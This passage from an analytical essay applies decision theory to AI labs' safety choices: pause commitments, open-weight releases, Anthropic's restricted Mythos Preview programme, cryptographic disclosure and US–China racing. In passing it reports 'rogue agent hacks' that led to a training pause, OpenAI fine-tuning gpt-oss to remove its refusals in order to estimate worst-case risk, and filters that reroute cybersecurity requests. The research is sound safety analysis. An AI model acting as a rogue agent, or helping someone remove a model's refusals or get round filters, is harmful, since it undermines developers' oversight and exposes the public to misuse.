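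A law or an outside body with real power could make such a promise more credible. Anthropic could change its promise with its board's approval, and it did so before reaching the levels where it expected the promise to become very hard to keep. Changing the promise then was more honest than breaking it later without warning, but it still gives rivals and regulators a reason to rely less on Anthropic's remaining promises, especially those that would be hard to keep.

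Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, argues that because AI changes fast, rigid commitments may bind a company to measures that do little for safety and keep it from moving its people to more useful work. He wants it to be hard to abandon a good policy for a bad reason, but he doesn't think every change should be hard. This is a good argument against fixing lists of technical safeguards years ahead. It is less convincing when applied to a promise to pause, which influences other people mainly if they expect the company to keep it even at great sacrifice.

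A strict promise can also have bad effects before the lab ever has to pause. A lab that must stop when it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look hard for one, and a rival that expects the lab to stop may invest more in overtaking it. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards. A company with less goodwill or less money might have used the uncertainty as an excuse to continue without them.

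Anthropic has still paused training since dropping the promise. In September 2026, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In November, Amodei said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling this delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The company evidently thinks a pause of this length does more good than harm, so its February argument must be about longer pauses.

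Anthropic decided on the six-week delay before rivals had a chance to respond to it. The same essay also announced an experimental rule that is closer to a policy. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. The wait is short, but other companies and lawmakers can see the rule in advance and decide whether to copy it.

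### What conditional commitments can do

The commitments in Anthropic's appendix are also policies, and could influence competitors before they apply. A rival might neglect safety because it fears that Anthropic would take advantage of its caution. A credible promise from Anthropic to match careful competitors would reduce that fear. Anthropic would give up little if the rival stayed careless, because the promise would not apply.

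For the same reason, conditional promises may never take effect. If three labs each promised to be careful once the other two were, all three could stay careless without breaking a promise, just as they could all be careful, so someone has to go first. Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead gives it a reason to go first, but only while its lead is clear.

Another obstacle is the need for evidence of competitors' safety measures. Suppose that Anthropic has two relevant competitors, each with a 70 percent chance of having strong safety measures, and that a competitor with strong measures has a 50 percent chance of being able to prove it. If the two competitors are independent, both have strong measures 49 percent of the time, but Anthropic has proof about both only 12 percent of the time (0.35 × 0.35). If a competitor with strong measures could prove it 90 percent of the time, Anthropic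 would have proof about both about 40 percent of the time. Outside evaluators with access to every lab could therefore make the commitment apply much more often, with no change to its wording.

Labs would be more tempted to break a conditional promise to go slowly than one about safeguards. When all the labs in Gan's model follow the coordinated pace, each would do better by secretly speeding up, because another month of delay reduces the hazard by far less than a racing lab would need to make waiting worthwhile. Labs that could quickly detect this and speed up in response might still hold each other to the slower pace, much as players in the race experiment could stay safe by copying each other. The labs in Gan's model cannot threaten to respond this way, because each chooses its speed only once.

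### If similar labs reason alike

If Anthropic decides to pause after weighing its evidence, similar labs with similar evidence may be reaching the same decision, which counts in favour of pausing under evidential decision theory (EDT).

Suppose that one of Gan's three labs is almost certain that all of them will keep racing. It also thinks that if it did find itself pausing, there would be a 20 percent chance that both the others had independently decided to pause too. CDT still compares a 57 percent risk with a 75 percent risk. EDT gives pausing a risk of:

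0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 57 ≈ 47 percent

Losing the safety work would now have to add about 28 points, instead of 18, to make pausing the worse choice. EDT also makes Anthropic's argument for carrying on look weaker. If every leading lab reasons that a pause is useless because the others won't pause, each helps make that assumption true. A lab that accepts this reasoning also has evidence that the others accept it.

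It is hard to tell from the labs' actions how closely their reasoning matches. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its model work days after Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. The two pauses suggest that the companies were thinking alike, although their public disagreement is evidence against this. But each company also had alarming evidence about its own models, which could explain its pause independently of the other's.

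## Releasing model weights to everyone

A developer that publishes a model's weights can never take them back, because other people already have copies. By contrast, a lab that pauses training can start again the next day, and Anthropic could restore its old promise. Releasing weights also affects how later developers judge their own models.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that can reason step by step and use tools such as web search. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing dangerous requests or to become better at causing harm, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

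### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but attackers can modify the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore modified the larger gpt-oss model as an attacker might. They first trained it to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing power who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

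OpenAI tested whether such an attacker could raise the model to High capability under its Preparedness Framework. The retrained model scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on almost every internal test, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both areas. The extra cybersecurity training barely helped, because most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which practice at hacking did not fix. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached High.

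OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It was generally the most capable, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of dangerous biological capability, and OpenAI released the weights.

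The researchers did not retrain the other open models, which would probably be more capable than their scores suggest after an attacker retrained them. The comparison therefore probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. But the researchers also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, which may have made gpt-oss look safer than it was, since a determined attacker might have found better methods. OpenAI also consulted three outside reviewers and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent.

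### A baseline that rises with each release

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than R1 on its tests. While OpenAI was still working on its assessment, two other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added these models to the comparison and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. This made the planned release look less significant, although gpt-oss itself was no safer than before.

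Once OpenAI published gpt-oss, the next developer could include it among the existing models when comparing its own. This comparison measures only marginal risk, the risk that the new model adds. Like OpenAI's rule for responding to a rival, it treats what is already available as fixed and leaves out how the new release will affect later decisions.

If developers publish any model that is at most 5 percent more dangerous than the most dangerous open model so far, ten releases in a row could raise the danger by about 63 percent. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach High or even Critical capability without any clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI's decision did not depend only on the comparison with other open models, because its High threshold is an absolute test.

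A release can also lead to others that would not have happened without it. Suppose that each release adds 1 percentage point of risk and raises by 30 percentage points the chance that another developer publishes a model it would otherwise have kept private. The second release can prompt a third in the same way, and so on. The expected increase in risk from the first release is then:

1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43 points

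Evidential and causal decision theory both give 1.43 points, because the first release causes the later ones. A developer that assumes the others will publish the same models whatever it does counts only 1 point.

### Ten releases at 1 percent each

Suppose that ten developers each publish a model, and each release adds a 1 percent chance of serious harm. The chance that none of them leads to serious harm is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, so the chance of at least one such harm is:

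1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 percent

Each developer can truthfully say that its own release carries a small risk. With 69 releases, the total would pass 50 percent.

The calculation is correct only if each release adds 1 percent on top of the earlier ones. If 1 percent is instead the risk each model would pose as the only open model in the world, the total could be much lower, because the models may be close substitutes. An attacker who can already download a suitable model gains little from nine more like it. The total could also be higher if each model is more capable than the last. The table uses invented figures to show how much these assumptions matter.

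| How the ten releases are related | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Each adds 1% to the risk from the earlier ones | 9.6% |
| The first adds 1%, and each later one adds half as much as the one before | 2.0% |
| All ten are perfect substitutes | 1.0% |
| The first adds 1%, and each later one adds a quarter more than the one before | 29% |
| There is a 10% chance that each release has a 10% chance of causing harm, and otherwise all are harmless | 6.5% |

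In the last row, each release still has an estimated risk of 1 percent beforehand, but the developers share uncertainty about whether models of this kind are dangerous. If ten releases pass without serious harm, the chance that they are dangerous falls from 10 percent to just under 4 percent. The eleventh developer can rely on this lower estimate only if any harm from the earlier releases would have appeared by then.

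Substitution mostly reduces the risk of misuse. The risks from models acting autonomously are closer to additive, as they are under OpenAI's rule.

The ten developers might also reason so similarly that they are certain to make the same choice, even if they decide in the same month without influencing one another. Each developer would then weigh the benefits of its own model against at most 1 point of risk under CDT, and the benefits of all ten models against 9.6 points under EDT. If the benefits add up as the risks do, the two theories usually agree, because both the benefits and the risk are about ten times as large under EDT. They can disagree if the benefits overlap more than the risks, for example if researchers need only one good open model but each model adds its own risk.

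### The value of waiting

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct some of its mistakes after release by banning a user, adding a filter or withdrawing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted by The Decoder, says that open weights create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Because a release is permanent, waiting can be better even when publishing immediately would do more good than harm on average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model is dangerous in a way that six more months of testing would reveal. Publishing a harmless model is worth 20 units now or 15 units in six months, while publishing a dangerous one does 100 units of harm.

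| | Harmless (90%) | Dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Test for six months, then publish if harmless | 15 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Publish now, if it were possible to recall the weights | 20 | −10 | 17 |

Waiting beats publishing now by 5.5 units. The third row shows an imaginary case in which the developer could recall a dangerous model after six months, with only a tenth of the damage done. In that case, the developer would do better to publish immediately and learn from experience. Waiting is valuable in this example because the developer can still publish later but can never recall the weights.

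Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something. The developer in this example should publish now if the tests would catch fewer than 45 percent of dangerous models, or if waiting would forfeit more than about 56 percent of the benefits.

The example also assumes that nobody else publishes a similar model during those six months. Suppose that a rival might, and that its model would be dangerous if this one is. If the chance of this is above 55 percent, waiting avoids too little harm to justify the delay (leaving aside any good the rival's model would do). The developer should compare this threshold with the chance that the rival publishes if the developer waits. A general forecast of 65 percent might be an average of 80 percent if the developer publishes and 50 percent if it waits. Waiting is then the better choice because 50 percent is below the threshold, even though the general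 forecast is above it.

Delaying the release of a model's weights denies researchers the chance to study and modify the model. OpenAI chose not to train the written reasoning of its gpt-oss models directly, partly so that outside researchers could study whether such reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Defenders may also lack a model they can run on their own machines, which matters if they cannot send sensitive code to another company. Customers remain more dependent on a few suppliers. According to The Decoder, AISI lists privacy, lower costs and a model that its provider cannot change or shut down among the benefits of open weights.

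### Moonshot's case for openness

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, made one of the more careful recent arguments for openness when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review, and that new capabilities should spread gradually. It did not want open-weight models to exceed what existing AI could already do in cyberattacks, and said that its model remained behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months.

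Moonshot also tried to make the model less dangerous before publishing it. It removed security-related material from two stages of training, then compared the result with a version trained with that material included. On an internal test of attacking skill, the unfiltered version succeeded at 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version at 81 percent. Few developers publish such comparisons, and this one makes Moonshot's argument easier to judge. But the effect was small, and Maier points out that 81 percent is still high for a model anyone can download.

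Under Moonshot's standard, open developers who all stayed three months behind the closed labs could not raise the limit by copying one another, as they could if releases were compared with other open models. But the limit would still rise as fast as the closed labs advanced, without a maximum. A closed model is also a poor guide to what attackers can already do, because its developer can watch for misuse and cut off access. Publishing weights with the same skills three months later can therefore still give attackers something new.

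### How far behind open models are

Open models now trail closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3.

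The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Earlier that year, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. These estimates support Moonshot's claim that it is at least three months behind in hacking, although outsiders cannot check the internal test it used.

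The choice of tests affects these estimates. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly eight to ten months on tests with private questions, compared with four to six months on public ones, so public tests may overstate how well open models perform. Raschka also notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

If the cybersecurity gap between open and closed models persists, a lab that keeps its weights private delays the spread of a new hacking ability by about half a year. An open model that matched the Critical cybersecurity capability of OpenAI's Astra would then appear around March or April 2027. Defenders could use the time to prepare, especially if they got access to the closed model before anyone else.

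Attackers are already using open models. Martin (2026) reported in November, in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre said attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, largely because hacking software was widely available alongside "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to models that companies run on their own servers.

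This is evidence that open weights contribute to attacks, but it does not show how many attacks would have happened without them. Some attackers could presumably have bought access from a reseller instead, and that kind of substitution makes the ten-release total too high. The centre also said the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new capability. Attackers can still do a lot of damage if lower costs let them try many more targets.

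Open models can also shorten the time defenders have to react. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Firefox's developers have to publish a fix before everyone can install it, and a cheap model that can turn published fixes into attacks makes this delay more dangerous.

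### Would openness slow the race?

So far, openness has mattered mainly because of what attackers and defenders can do with a model. Openness also changes how much a lab gains by getting ahead of its competitors. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately publishes every capability finding, labs slow to the pace they would choose together.

A lab in a race has an incentive to go too fast because arriving early improves its chance of winning and because it bears only part of the danger it creates. Publishing model weights immediately removes both of these reasons.

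All the labs now work from the same findings, so a lab that does more research brings the next stage forward for everyone without changing its own chance of winning the prize. With three identical labs, that chance stays at one third.

The benefit of speed also shrinks to match the danger. When three labs share their findings, one lab's extra research moves the whole group forward by a third as much as if all three had done the same. The lab therefore gets only a third of the time saved, instead of all of it, and still adds a third of the danger. For N labs, the point at which a lab stops speeding up is:

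(1/N) × extra danger = (1/N) × r × months saved

Again, r is the monthly discount rate, and the extra danger and the months saved are those that would result if every lab did a little more research. The two fractions cancel, and dividing by the months saved leaves V = r, where V is the value of a month. This is the same condition as under a common rule.

| Three labs in Gan's model | Research share | Length of takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
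|---|---|---|---|
| Racing with private findings | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Private findings, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Immediate publication of all findings | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal:

- A lab that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for that long.
- A lab that keeps some of its research private can still use it to get ahead.
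- Foreign rivals can use the findings too, and Gan's model leaves them out.

Moonshot's release is a small example of the first problem. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own products in late October and promised on the Kimi website to publish the weights by November 4. A delay of under two weeks matters little in Gan's model, where even a three-month head start raises a lab's chance of beating two equal rivals only from 33 to about 38 percent. But such delays do not include the time between a lab's discovery and the launch of a product that uses it.

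Publishing weights lets other people run and modify a model, but it doesn't reveal how the developer made it. Maier notes that Moonshot's announcement gave no information about the training data, the computing power used or any changes to the model's design. OpenAI described the design of gpt-oss in some detail, but the model was weaker than o3 and OpenAI kept its best training methods private. Competitors therefore did not catch up with OpenAI's most advanced research, and OpenAI could still gain by getting further ahead.

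Releasing weights can thus increase misuse without doing much to slow the race. Gan's result also does not show whether full publication would be safer overall. The danger in Gan's model comes from AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and the model leaves out the harm attackers could do with the published findings.

Nick Bostrom's paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) took a less hopeful view of the race, arguing that openness about source code and scientific results could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer with a long lead can use some of that lead to work on safety, but one whose rivals are close behind might lose the race by taking any precaution that slows it down.

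Bostrom's argument applies to partial openness, which brings labs closer together but still lets one of them finish first. Similarly, in Gan's model, gaining a month raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.9 percentage points when two labs are level, but by only about 1.5 points for either lab when one is already a year ahead. Releases that help the weaker lab catch up can therefore give both labs more reason to hurry, even though complete and immediate publication would remove that reason.

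Bostrom was more positive about openness on safety methods, which can reduce the danger without helping rivals build stronger models. In Gan's model, better safety research at every lab lowers the risk, but labs respond by racing faster. If the research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk falls from 75 to 63 percent if labs keep their original speed, but only to 66 percent after they speed up, which cancels about a quarter of the gain.

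## Giving Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives attackers and defenders access at the same time. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it thought could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It kept the model from the public and gave access to organisations that maintain widely used software.

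According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in video software, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and feared that some would be careless with them. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. It also offered up to $100 million of free use.

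### What the partners found and repaired

In a May update, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, most of them within a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs were slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design repairs. The count was low partly because it was early, since developers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

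Several months later, the backlog was still large. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings of all severities. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs, still under 2 percent of the findings. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but took the numbers from Anthropic's own records. The numbers cover open-source projects, so they exclude repairs that companies such as Microsoft made to their own products.

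### The general release in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Eighteen days earlier, it had said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* describes the safeguards Anthropic now considered robust enough. Automatic filters look for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Most users could therefore use the stronger model without its hacking skills, as long as nobody found a way round the filters. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, with weaker filters for those who qualify.

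### How large the advance was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about two skills. One is exploitation, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

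Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations in May was 262 percent above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

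The security expert Bruce Schneier was blunter in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and saying it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI thought Mythos's clearest advantages in this area were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. But its judgements of severity were still unreliable. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by the time of Garrity's count, Claude considered 92 percent serious and the maintainers only 51 percent.

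The evidence therefore supports keeping the model from attackers more clearly than it shows how much the model helped defenders.

### Repairing flaws before the ability spreads

Anthropic could not stop other developers from building similar models, but it could affect how many software flaws remained unrepaired when they did. Project Glasswing aimed to reduce that number. A fixed-probability assessment would miss this benefit because it would treat software as equally vulnerable to attackers whether or not defenders get the model first.

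Suppose that defenders repair 15 percent of the remaining flaws each month with the model and 5 percent without it, and that the ability becomes common after six months. These numbers are invented. The share of flaws remaining at that point is:

With the model: 0.85⁶ ≈ 38 percent

Without the model: 0.95⁶ ≈ 74 percent

But suppose the announcement makes rivals hurry, and the ability becomes common after only four months. Then 0.85⁴, or about 52 percent, of the flaws remain.

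| Choice | When the ability becomes common | Flaws remaining at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model to everyone | Immediately | 100% |
| Keep the model secret | After six months | 74% |
| Defenders first, with no effect on rivals | After six months | 38% |
| Defenders first, and rivals speed up by two months | After four months | 52% |

Rivals' faster progress cancels about 14 of the 36 points that defenders gained. The announcement would cancel the whole gain if it led rivals to develop the ability just over four months sooner. EDT and CDT give the same result in this example because Anthropic's choice causes both the repairs and the rivals' speedup.

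Epoch AI's estimate suggests that other labs would match Mythos Preview after about seven months if they keep to the trend, though they could take as few as three or as many as 13. If they take three months, 61 percent of flaws remain if defenders have the model and 86 percent if they don't. If they take 13 months, 12 percent remain with the model and 51 percent without it.

The assumed repair rate is more doubtful. A model that finds flaws ten times faster doesn't help much if people can't repair them any faster. If defenders with the model repair only 6 percent of the remaining flaws each month, 69 percent are left after six months. If the announcement also speeds up rivals by two months, defenders have only four months and 78 percent are left, which is worse than keeping the model secret. To match secrecy in four months, defenders would have to repair about 7.4 percent a month.

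The extra spending also matters. Suppose that defenders could have repaired 10 percent a month if someone had quietly paid for them to use public models. After six months, 53 percent of the flaws would remain, almost the same as with Mythos Preview and faster rivals. To judge the strategy properly, Anthropic would have to estimate:

- how long it would take for the ability to spread without an announcement
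- how much sooner it would spread because of the announcement
- how quickly defenders would repair flaws with the model, and with public models and the same budget
- what share of the important flaws is in the participants' software
- how quickly users would install the repairs, and how many new flaws developers would add
- how likely a participant would be to leak the model or a list of unrepaired flaws

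### What the announcement reveals

Rivals can learn from an announcement even if it contains no technical secrets. Anthropic said Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from its general skill at coding and reasoning. A rival could infer that it might get the same ability by improving its ordinary models, and might find it easier to justify the expense of doing so.

It is hard to tell how much the announcement sped anyone up. GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of Mythos Preview by June, which probably reflects work OpenAI had begun before April. Anthropic's success was evidence that its rivals were close, because they use similar methods. But Anthropic had that evidence whether or not it announced the model, so Anthropic should count only the extra speed the announcement caused.

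The announcement could also influence what rivals do once they have the ability. When OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical threshold in September, the company planned to release it broadly but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If Anthropic's example encouraged this, it gave defenders more time. OpenAI might have done this anyway, since its own framework required safeguards.

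Because Project Glasswing was public, it also prompted defenders outside the project to act, which a secret programme could not have done. Anthropic said that the project had spurred many other organisations to check their code with public models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies warned organisations that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

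Anthropic tried to disclose that flaws existed without revealing their details. For many unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file about the flaw. The code reveals almost nothing about the file, but Anthropic can later use it to prove what it knew when it published the code.

### Who gets the head start

The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he noted Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

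The restriction also let the chosen companies fix their products before their competitors could, using a model that those competitors could not buy. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the launch partners, sell security products, so early access could help them win customers. Anthropic had practical reasons to choose large suppliers, because one fix to a common operating system protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work, which would make the choice of participants depend less on one company's interests.

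Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. This left fewer organisations without access, but the model or its findings could also leak from any of the new participants.

Organisations without access could end up worse off than if Anthropic had said nothing. In the example, they repair 5 percent of their remaining flaws each month. If the announcement shortens the time before the ability spreads from six months to four, 81 percent of their flaws remain when it does, instead of 74 percent. They avoid this loss only if the warning leads them to repair at least 7.4 percent a month.

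If participants' software contains less than about 27 percent of the flaws and the announcement speeds up rivals by two months, more flaws remain worldwide than if Anthropic had kept the model secret.

A hospital without access to Claude Mythos Preview still benefits when Microsoft fixes security flaws in Windows, but only after the hospital installs the update. If it is slow to update, the fix may even put it at greater risk, because AI models can turn published fixes into attacks, as GLM 5.3 did for Firefox. The hospital gets no such help with software that only it uses.

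### Weaknesses in encryption

Later in 2026, AI companies faced a similar choice about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. In July, Anthropic had published new attacks on two cryptographic methods because the attacks did not affect any system in use. Anthropic and OpenAI then separately found weaknesses that affected systems in use and reported them privately to the US government.

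On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

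Defenders could act on this without knowing how the attacks worked, but attackers also learned that there was something to find. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed early, gave a further clue when he told people to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common older methods (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

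A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, says that the announcement prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to stronger encryption and triggered a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

According to the same report, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused the research at the NSA's request. VandeHei (2026) says in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it is unclear whether all the labs paused it, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make decisions about whether such research should continue.

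The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser took a different view in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. The companies cited her argument in their statement, which did not mention a pause.

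Goldwasser's argument is about what adversaries might discover on their own, while the officials were worried about what adversaries might steal. Suppose, again using invented figures, that an adversary has a 10 percent chance of discovering an attack before defenders finish switching, and that continued research gives it a separate 5 percent chance of stealing one. Its total chance of getting an attack is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 percent. But the research might also persuade defenders to switch sooner. If this halved the adversary's chance of discovering an attack in time, the total would be 9.75 percent, slightly below the 10 percent with a pause. Better security at the labs would strengthen Goldwasser's case by reducing the chance of theft.

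The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they have the means. Switching to new encryption sooner will not protect the copies they already hold.

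## Racing a rival country: influence and correlation

The code-breaking research that officials feared China could steal is one part of a larger contest between the United States and China. Many people in American politics and the AI industry think the United States must build powerful AI as fast as it can, or China will build it first.

In one online dispute over this view, the case for racing was a rough expected-value model in which extinction has a value of 0.

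| | Chance of extinction | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US wins a race to AGI | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China wins a race to AGI | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| The US drops out and China builds AGI | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| A joint international project builds AGI | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With slightly better than even odds of winning, racing was worth about 0.75, a little more than dropping out. A 13 percent chance of persuading China to join the international project would cancel that advantage.

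Critics objected that the calculation assumes China will build AGI unless it joins the project. If both governments would rather go slowly together than race, but each makes this calculation separately, both will race and end up worse off. Defenders replied that the two governments are nothing like copies of each other, and that a government can account for its rival's reactions without assuming they are copies. The two sides were partly talking about different reasons China might pause. It might pause because it saw the US pause, or because the same reasoning had persuaded both governments.

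### Two countries, two choices

Suppose a country and its rival must each either pause their most advanced AI work or race. The country scores the possible outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 80 | 40 |
| Race | 85 | 50 |

Racing is the dominant strategy, scoring 5 points more than pausing if the rival pauses and 10 more if it races. If the rival has the same scores, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each country gets 50 when both race but would get 80 if both paused.

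Let a be the chance that the rival pauses if the country pauses, and b the chance that the rival pauses if the country races. The expected scores are:

Pause: 80a + 40(1 − a) = 40 + 40a

Race: 85b + 50(1 − b) = 50 + 35b

Pausing is better when 40a − 35b is more than 10.

| a | b | Pause | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 67.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 68 | 60.5 |

A fixed-probability assessment sets a equal to b, so it always favours racing. Pausing is the better choice only if a exceeds b by at least 14 to 25 percentage points, depending on how likely the rival is to pause anyway.

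Now suppose the last row is right about the evidence, so the rival has a 70 percent chance of pausing if the country pauses and a 30 percent chance if it races. EDT counts the whole gap and recommends pausing. CDT counts only the part that the country's choice would cause. If that is half the gap, CDT uses 60 and 40 percent instead, and it is indifferent because both acts score 64. It favours pausing if more than half the gap is causal and racing if less than half is.

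### Splitting the gap

A gap can be half causal if both governments respond to the same news. Suppose both governments read new research on AI risk, which is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. The country pauses 75 percent of the time after alarming research and 25 percent after reassuring research. The table gives the rival's chance of pausing.

| | If the country pauses | If the country races |
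|---|---|---|
| Alarming research | 80% | 60% |
| Reassuring research | 40% | 20% |

In both rows, a pause raises the rival's chance of pausing by 20 points. An observer who has not read the research and sees the country pause also learns that the news was probably alarming, and should put the rival's chance of pausing at 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40, or 70 percent. If the observer sees the country race, the figure is 30 percent. Of this 40-point difference, 20 points come from the pause's influence on the rival and 20 from the shared research.

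EDT and CDT agree when the government itself has read the research, just as they did for the government that knew it was afraid. Both favor pausing if the research was alarming (72 to 71) and racing if it was reassuring (57 to 56). They disagree again only if the two governments also tend to weigh the same research in the same way, for reasons neither can see in itself before deciding.

### Are two governments alike enough?

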